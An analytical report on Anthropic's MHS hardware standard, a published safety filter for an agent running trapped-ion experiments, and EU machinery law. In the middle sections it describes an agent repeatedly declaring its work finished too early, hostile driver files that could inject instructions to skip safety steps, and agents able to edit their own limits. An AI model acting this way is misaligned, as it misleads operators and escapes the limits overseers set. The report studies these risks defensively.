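| Commitment | When | Scope or test of completion | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
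| Make MHS open source | After more work on the standard | No licence named and no full list of the remaining work | No sign of a release |
| Release findings from the preview | At the open-source release | "Findings", without saying which | Not yet due |
| Build more safety evaluations with launch partners | During the preview | No number, subject or pass mark, and no promise to publish them | Nothing public |
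| Develop a physical safety roadmap | Not stated | Policy and enforcement against misuse | Nothing public |

Anthropic promised to publish the findings "as part of our guidance for deploying the standard safely", so they are not late. But the guidance and the standard will come out together, so laboratories could start using MHS before anyone outside the preview has checked the advice. Publishing a draft of the guidance a few months early would avoid this. The wording also lets Anthropic choose which findings to release, so it could publish only successful runs and still keep its promise.

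Anthropic may have a good reason to keep some evaluations private. The answers to a public test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then pass without being any safer. Anthropic could still publish the method and the results. The robotics tests that Anthropic published before the preview don't fulfil the commitment, because they measured abilities such as balancing and navigation and didn't use MHS.

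Anthropic says only that it is "developing" the physical safety roadmap, and has not promised to publish it. The name might lead readers to expect a public document because the company already publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets target dates for most of its goals and logs the outcomes. One goal was to build an automated system for attacking Anthropic's own safeguards by 1 January 2027, with findings more substantial than those of outside bug hunters. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. The log also shows that Anthropic moved a security deadline from 15 May to 30 September and decided not to renew a goal on data retention.

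None of the goals in the October version of the Frontier Safety Roadmap covers MHS or physical devices. Outsiders can see when a goal on that roadmap falls behind schedule, but they cannot tell whether the physical safety roadmap is on schedule.

### The rules for using Claude with equipment

Some rules on the roadmap's subject are already public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has requirements for what it calls "High-risk Physical Actions". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an archive that captured the text three weeks earlier. The policy sets three conditions:

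- a qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time;
- the equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services;
- the equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any operating limits, such as those on speed, temperature or dose.

A limit that appears only in an MHS reference file would fail the third condition because it relies on the model to comply. A check in the driver would probably pass if the agent cannot rewrite the driver. The first condition requires a person who is able to observe, but that person does not have to be watching, so a scientist at home with a video link and a remote stop button might qualify. QuEra's overnight trial took place before this version of the policy, but other laboratories that want to copy it with equipment that counts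 as high-risk will have to settle whether remote supervision is enough.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the company's products and can warn users or slow, limit, or end their access. The company's usage policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to those products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

This monitoring can catch misuse that a driver would miss, because a user who asks Claude to plan a whole experiment may reveal that the incubator will hold a pathogen. Anthropic's products also block some outputs as Claude generates them, and biologists with a legitimate need can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. All of this applies only while the user keeps talking to Claude. Once Claude has written a deterministic script, the laboratory can run it every night without sending anything to Anthropic.

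Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks after the company released agents that could write code and operate a computer. If the rules for physical equipment develop the same way, Anthropic will add some of them only after laboratories have had agents running their machines for a while.

### What Anthropic can no longer control after release

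During the preview, Anthropic can turn applicants away. After an open release, anyone can download MHS, and Anthropic can control its use only through Claude accounts. But MHS works with any model, and Forlini notes that this includes open-source ones. People who use another company's model are subject to that company's rules, while those who run an open model on their own computer have no provider monitoring their work and no account that can be closed.

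An open release also lets people alter the drivers. Someone who finds a robotic arm too slow might double the speed limit in its driver. The energy of a moving arm is

*E* = ½*mv*²

where *m* is its mass and *v* is its speed, so at twice the speed it hits an obstacle with four times the energy. If that person shares the driver, the next laboratory may install it without knowing that anyone changed the limit.

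Other users will write poor limits from scratch. The safe speed of a centrifuge, for example, depends on the rotor fitted to it. A student who writes a driver for a second-hand machine might copy the highest speed in the manual, and the driver would then allow speeds that could be too fast for the rotor inside.

Supporters of open release can reply that manufacturers will write many of the drivers. A manufacturer knows its machine better than most users do, and the limits it sets protect the device whichever model controls it, provided those limits are inside the device. But Anthropic's description suggests that the driver may run on the laboratory's own computer, where the owner can replace it.

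A manufacturer could deal with this by setting an absolute limit in the machine's built-in software (its firmware) and a tighter one in the driver. Replacing the driver would then remove only the tighter limit. The manufacturer could also digitally sign its drivers so that a laboratory could tell an original from an altered copy.

Open release also allows outside testing, which MHS needs. elmerdata.ai found no independent security evaluation of it. The day after the launch, *Anthropic MHS Gives AI Agents Control of Machines* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised questions about permissions, monitoring and operational security. Outsiders cannot answer these questions without the specification. With the specification, a university group could build a driver, try to get a forbidden command past it and publish the result.

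Attackers could study openly released code, but more testers will also find more of the unnoticed errors that cause most accidents. Openness does less to prevent misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm can keep using the old version after it has been corrected.

### How far the Model Context Protocol is a precedent

Anthropic compares MHS with MCP. "What MCP did for software, MHS will do for the hardware world," Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told TNW. Anthropic open-sourced MCP in November 2024. Much of its security guidance developed in later revisions, as did its authorisation rules, which govern how a service checks who is calling it and what that caller may do.

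MCP came into use before its safeguards had matured. In September 2025, ten months after MCP's release, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* described how Claude and other models could already use the protocol to answer email, edit spreadsheets and connect to the payment company Stripe.

Some security problems with software agents would carry over to laboratories. In a document on agent security, Anthropic lists prompt injection, in which hostile text misleads an agent, and supply-chain risks for tools, such as connectors from untrustworthy sources. An MHS reference file could expose an agent to both, because whoever wrote the driver's tags controls much of what the agent reads. A driver from an unknown website could declare a limit that is far too high or include an instruction to skip a safety step.

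MCP is a more encouraging precedent on governance. Anthropic announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that it was giving MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Block and OpenAI also contributed projects. MCP kept its existing maintainers and decision-making process. The MHS announcement contains no similar plan, though a neutral owner would make it easier for Anthropic's competitors to contribute tests and corrections.

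The comparison with MCP fails when something goes wrong. A laboratory cannot restore a patient's biopsy the way a company can restore a deleted spreadsheet from a backup or refund a mistaken payment. Software fixes also spread more slowly. An email provider can repair its MCP server once for all its customers, but each laboratory has to update its own instruments, and many avoid changing software in the middle of a study.

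Hardware also has some safety advantages. An attacker needs a reachable machine loaded with the right material, and an interlock wired into a centrifuge's lid works whatever the software does. These advantages reduce the number of ways to cause harm but do not help a laboratory whose own agent makes a mistake. Adding authorisation after release was a risk with MCP and would be a larger one with MHS. The first public version should already define who may operate a device and who may change its limits.

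### A published safeguard for trapped-ion experiments

Researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland have already published a safeguard of this general kind. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that ran experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms or molecules held in place by electric fields. ARTIQ is the control system that times the laser and radio pulses to the nanosecond. The agent wrote its own ARTIQ programs instead of choosing from prepared routines and reached the equipment through MCP. The system does not use MHS.

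Every request from the agent goes to a program called the safety-filter. The filter passes a request on only if it has a token, a digital permit tied to the exact contents of that request. If the agent changes one number in an approved script, it needs a new token. The automatic review has four steps:

1. The filter searches the script for forbidden constructs, such as calls to the computer's operating system.
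2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script and records every hardware operation it would perform.
3. The filter compares each operation, such as a frequency or a voltage, with bounds that the operator has set for that device.
4. If every operation is within bounds, the filter issues a token. If one exceeds them, the filter blocks the request. It also blocks the request and refers it to a person if the script uses a device with no bounds or if the simulator cannot reach a verdict.

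A person must issue the token for actions with irreversible consequences, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. The filter rejects any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms. A log that nobody can edit records every request and decision. No language model takes part in the decisions, so persuasive arguments from the agent don't affect them.

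Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes or is misled by text it reads, not for a determined attacker. The filter also checks only whether the hardware is safe. A script can stay within every bound and still run a meaningless experiment, as with the hypothetical incubator that heats living cells to a permitted 60 °C.

Reviewing a whole script in advance can miss operations that depend on measurements, a drawback that a check in an MHS driver should not have. The simulator has no real measurements and always returns a count of zero photons, so it follows only one path through the script. A script with *n* yes-or-no measurements can have up to 2ⁿ paths, more than a million for 20 measurements. The filter can therefore fully check only scripts whose operations are fixed before the run.

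QuEra's relocking script would not qualify, because it reads the instruments first and bases each action on the readings. A driver that checks every command as it arrives can handle such a script. A laboratory could use both this kind of driver and the advance review, which can reject a bad script before anything moves.

### How the filter performed

On control hardware in Maryland, the team ran 1,932 scripts through the filter and did about 250 further tests of its internal workings. The filter approved all 631 scripts that represented realistic calibration work. By the rule of three, it would wrongly reject fewer than about 0.5 per cent of similar scripts (3/631 ≈ 0.005). It blocked every script whose intended action exceeded a configured limit, including scripts in which a value built up gradually over many repetitions.

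The filter approved some scripts that the team had written to get around it. Wang and colleagues attribute many of these approvals to the operator, who might have left a device out of the configuration or entered the wrong limit. They consider three other weaknesses unresolved. The search for forbidden constructs can miss disguised ones, and the simulator does not reproduce every feature of the real devices. A separate tool can also run a file before the filter has reviewed it. The team allowed this for convenience and plans to prevent it.

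A short summary can easily omit these qualifications. National Quantum Laboratory's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes more than 1,900 scripts as adversarial, although about a third were ordinary calibration work. It also repeats the team's statement that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, which is true only of requests within the filter's stated scope. A claim that MHS enforces its limits will need similar qualifications.

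To save time, the filter does not simulate a script again once it has passed. If the operator later tightens a limit, the earlier approval remains valid until the operator cancels it by hand. A laboratory could therefore lower a laser's permitted power and still run last week's script at the old power.

The preprint gives an unusually open account of human help. The agent built a calibration procedure in five stages and needed advice in only one. In that stage, the operator asked for more measurements, a stricter test of the fit and a faster sequence. The agent cut the sequence from about 80 to 19 milliseconds.

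The agent had more trouble with a second task, cancelling magnetic noise from the power line that was spoiling the ion's quantum state within about 0.18 milliseconds. The finished correction extended that time to about 1.5 milliseconds, but the agent repeatedly declared the work finished too early, and the operator had to redirect it. When the researchers later asked the same model the underlying technical questions in a fresh session, it answered correctly. They conclude that the agent had the knowledge it needed but failed to recognize that its approach had reached its limit, though they base this on a single campaign.

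The table of advice leaves out minor technical corrections and physical jobs such as reloading ions and relocking lasers. These omissions make sense in a study of the agent's reasoning, but a laboratory that wants to run the system overnight would need to know how often this work was required, because somebody has to be there to do it.

The team tested its own system, so this is not an independent evaluation either. But the code is public, so others can repeat the attacks. The team also plans a long unattended run, which would show how often an agent produces risky code in ordinary use.

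### What useful guidance would report

The preprint gives more detail about what its safeguard refuses and allows than any public account of MHS does. Anthropic's guidance could do the same, starting with a count of every trial. Suppose a partner makes 60 runs, excludes 10 for "setup problems" and succeeds in 48 of the other 50. It could report a 96 per cent success rate, but a laboratory with the same setup problems would succeed only 80 per cent of the time. The guidance should give both figures and explain the exclusions.

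Data on refused commands need to include how many of the dangerous commands testers deliberately sent were blocked, and how many legitimate commands the system blocked by mistake. The number of refusals in normal operation is hard to interpret alone, because zero could mean that the agent never made a serious error or that the limits were too loose to catch one.

A count of human interventions should include physical work, such as the sample that an operator apparently carried to Tetsuwan's centrifuge. It should also separate help the agent asked for from help a person offered after noticing a problem, because an agent that often needs rescuing but never asks for help is unsafe to leave alone, while one that asks often is just inconvenient.

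For each failure, the guidance should describe what the equipment did next, because a robotic arm that stops while holding a plate causes a delay, but one that continues with the wrong plate can ruin a study. elmerdata.ai recommends recording the software and driver versions, the calibration state, the identity of the samples and every approval, so that someone can reconstruct the run later. It warns against relying on the agent's chat log, which cannot prove what the machines did.

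The guidance also has to explain who may change a limit. At Duke, the operator sets the limits, and the agent connects through a restricted channel that prevents it from opening a command line. MHS lets agents use a command line, and an agent that can edit the driver's files from there can change its own limits. Anthropic should therefore specify which account the driver runs under, whether the agent can write to the driver's files, and whether a new limit cancels approvals given under the old one.

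Some partners may not want to publish all this, because a list of failures could discourage people from buying their equipment. Anthropic could combine the results by type of device and leave out the product names. Users would then learn how often robotic arms fail under an agent's control, but not which products to avoid.

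## European machinery law and the limits in a driver

In the European Union, a person who writes a limit into an MHS driver may take on legal duties. TNW argues that a file restricting a robotic arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so its author may have written a regulated safety component. That is plausible when the limit is the only thing that stops the arm from hurting someone, but much less plausible when the arm has its own protection.

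The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, so no court can yet have applied its product rules to a driver.

### Amendments and attempts at delay in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the machinery rules in July but left the January date and the definition of a safety component unchanged. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* and a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly, where the rules also apply, confirm the date.

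The amendment mainly concerns AI systems that themselves act as safety components or count as machinery. It moves most of their requirements from the EU's AI Act to the machinery rules. The European Commission must write the new requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards would not be ready until late 2026. Industry associations also asked to postpone independent assessment of AI safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on them. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed both requests.

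In April, the European Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The July amendment did not postpone the independent assessments either.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the regulation, a safety component is a physical or digital part of a machine, including software, that meets four conditions:

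- its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function;
- somebody places it on the market independently;
- its failure would endanger people;
- the machine can work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

A safety function carries out a measure meant to remove or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. The regulation's examples of safety components include emergency stops and "software ensuring safety functions".

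Many MHS limits would not qualify because they protect only the experiment. If Janelia's cap on laser power failed, the laser might bleach a sample, and if a narrow incubator range failed, the cells might die. Neither failure would endanger a person, although the failure of a laser cap that protected someone's eyes would.

TNW's word "file" could also mislead, because the reference file describes a limit to the model, while the driver enforces it. The regulation requires manufacturers to design out hazards first, then add protective measures, and finally inform users of the remaining risks. A limit that exists only as text for a model resembles the last step, so the driver's check is more likely to be the safety component. The stored number still matters, because manufacturers must protect data critical to a machine's compliance from accidental or deliberate corruption.

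### Why a fixed limit rarely needs an outside assessor

For most machines, the manufacturer itself assesses the product, declares that it conforms and adds the CE mark. Some categories involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts; safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning | A notified body must take part |
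| Annex I, Part B | Certain saws and metal presses; logic units that ensure safety functions | The manufacturer alone, if it fully applies harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body must take part |
| Not in Annex I | Robotic arms as a class; software with a fixed safety function, unless it counts as a logic unit | The manufacturer |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards manufacturers can follow to show that a product meets the law. TNW is right that self-declaration is not enough for some high-risk categories, but a speed limit does not fall under Part A just because an AI agent requests the movements.

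Part A covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A driver that rejects every speed above 150 mm/s doesn't learn, and it always handles the same request the same way, even if Claude wrote the check. According to the regulation's introductory text, the rules on outside assessment of safety software also should not apply to software incapable of learning or evolving.

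The answer could change if a model provided the protection itself, for example by watching a camera and slowing the arm when a person came near. It is unclear whether such a model is "self-evolving" if its developer froze it after training. The introductory text lists opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen model has both, but it no longer learns while in use. If a machine with such a system built in fell under Part A, the notified body would assess only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

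A fixed limit could still fall under Part B if the driver counted as a logic unit, a term the regulation does not define. A driver that receives a speed and determines whether to pass it on might fit the term's ordinary meaning, but the introductory text on software that cannot learn suggests otherwise. If the driver did count, its author could avoid using a notified body only by applying standards that cover every relevant requirement. In April, the standard on protection against corruption was still a draft, and publication was planned for October.

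### An arm with its own safety controller

In the first test case, a factory arm has a certified safety controller that stops it if it exceeds 250 mm/s, and an MHS driver refuses any command above 150 mm/s. If the driver failed, an agent could run the arm at up to 250 mm/s before the controller stopped it. If the manufacturer's risk assessment found that speed safe for the people nearby, the driver's failure would probably not endanger them. The driver's limit would then be an ordinary operating setting, and TNW's argument would fail.

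One objection is that the failure still increases the risk, since an arm at 250 mm/s has nearly three times the kinetic energy it has at 150 mm/s. This objection is much stronger if the factory relies on the lower speed, perhaps by removing a fence or letting staff work closer to the arm.

The notified bodies have agreed that a manufacturer who adds an extra guard for any reason must make it meet all the requirements for guards. Their example is an interlock that the law did not require, which a user might trust to stop the machine instead of switching off the power. Their answer covers guards rather than speed limits in software and does not bind courts, but people could rely on an MHS limit in the same way.

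### An arm with no other protection

In the second case, the arm can move at 2 m/s and has no fence or safety controller. People work beside it, and only the MHS driver keeps it to 150 mm/s. If the driver fails, the arm could hit someone with about 178 times the energy it has at 150 mm/s. A driver that a company supplied separately for this purpose would probably meet all four conditions, and TNW would be right.

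The driver would then have to be very reliable. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) gives an example from press brakes, which bend sheet metal. On some press brakes, a speed limit of 10 mm/s and a control that the operator has to keep holding can form part of the protection for a secondary tool. The speed limit must reach performance level d, which under the relevant standard means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

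That recommendation does not apply to robotic arms, but it shows that a protective speed limit can require much more than comparing two numbers. By the rule of three, demonstrating such reliability through use alone would take three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or almost 29 years for fifty arms each running 40 hours a week. Engineers therefore rely mainly on design, such as duplicate circuits and automatic fault detection. A driver on an ordinary laboratory computer would be unlikely to achieve that reliability.

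Two other requirements would cause trouble for MHS:

- **Bypassing:** A protective device must not be easy to bypass, but an agent might still reach the arm through the manufacturer's original interface.
- **Changing limits:** The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where this could create a hazard. An MHS limit that protects people would therefore need a lock, even if users could freely edit limits that protect samples.

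The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to stay within their "defined task and movement space". A limit on an arm's angles could help a manufacturer meet this requirement. It is unsettled whether the requirement applies when the learning system is an outside agent connected to the arm over a network.

### Free specifications and free drivers

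Giving a driver away would not by itself exempt it from the law. The regulation covers products that a company supplies as part of its business, even if it charges nothing for them. The regulation's list of exclusions does not include open-source software.

A specification is different because it only tells developers how to write a driver. The MHS specification would not set a speed for any particular arm or block any command, so publishing it would probably not make Anthropic a manufacturer. If Anthropic also released ready-made code that enforces limits, it would be less clear whether it was a manufacturer. The code would be free, but Anthropic sells Claude, and an authority might see the release as part of that business. A volunteer who shares a driver with no commercial purpose would have a stronger case for exemption.

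A driver sold only as part of a machine is not a safety component, because it is not placed on the market independently. The manufacturer is still just as responsible, since the whole machine, including its driver, must meet the safety requirements.

A driver's author might try to avoid the duty by stating that the driver's limits are not meant to protect people. The July amendment gives this approach some support, but only under the AI Act. Under that law, whether a component fulfils a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the AI system's provider determines. The machinery rules also refer to what a component's maker "designed or intended", but they require manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse too. A disclaimer would be less convincing if the driver's reference file described its speed cap as a safety limit.

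### Machines in research laboratories

Some laboratories will be exempt because the regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig that scientists build for one study might qualify. A standard robotic arm or liquid handler that stays on the bench for years probably would not, even if only researchers use it. The regulation does not define "temporary", so a custom rig that a laboratory keeps extending is harder to classify.

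Outside this exemption, a laboratory that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer and must comply with the regulation before first using it. Several machines that work together as a single whole can count as one machine. This could matter for MHS, which makes machines easy to connect. A European laboratory that copied Carnegie Mellon's combination of an arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader might become the manufacturer of the combination.

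It would have to assess the risks between the machines as well as those within each one. Its emergency stop would also have to halt any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

### Who would probably be responsible

| Situation | Who would probably carry the duty |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer sells an arm with an MHS driver included | The manufacturer, for the whole product |
| A company supplies a driver separately to protect people | The company, for the driver |
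| An integrator combines an arm with a gripper and other machines | The integrator, for the finished installation |
| A factory raises a protective limit and then needs new guards | The factory, if this counts as a substantial modification |
| Anthropic publishes only the specification | Not Anthropic; whoever builds a regulated product with it |

More than one of these can apply at once. In the second test case, the driver's author would be responsible for the driver, and the integrator would have to check that the driver was good enough for the finished installation.

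A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make certain further protection necessary, such as new guards that require changes to the existing safety control system. Doubling an arm's speed limit could meet this test, but lowering it normally would not. A person who makes such a change at work takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a non-professional who changes a machine for personal use does not.

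These duties would be heavy for a small team. A manufacturer must assess the risks and keep technical documentation for at least ten years. If a product presents a risk because it does not comply, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it and immediately inform the national authorities.

The Commission is writing a guide that may clarify some of this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. The guide's editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and none of the four chapters deals specifically with software as a safety component. The guide will not be legally binding, so an authority or court could still take a different view of an MHS driver.
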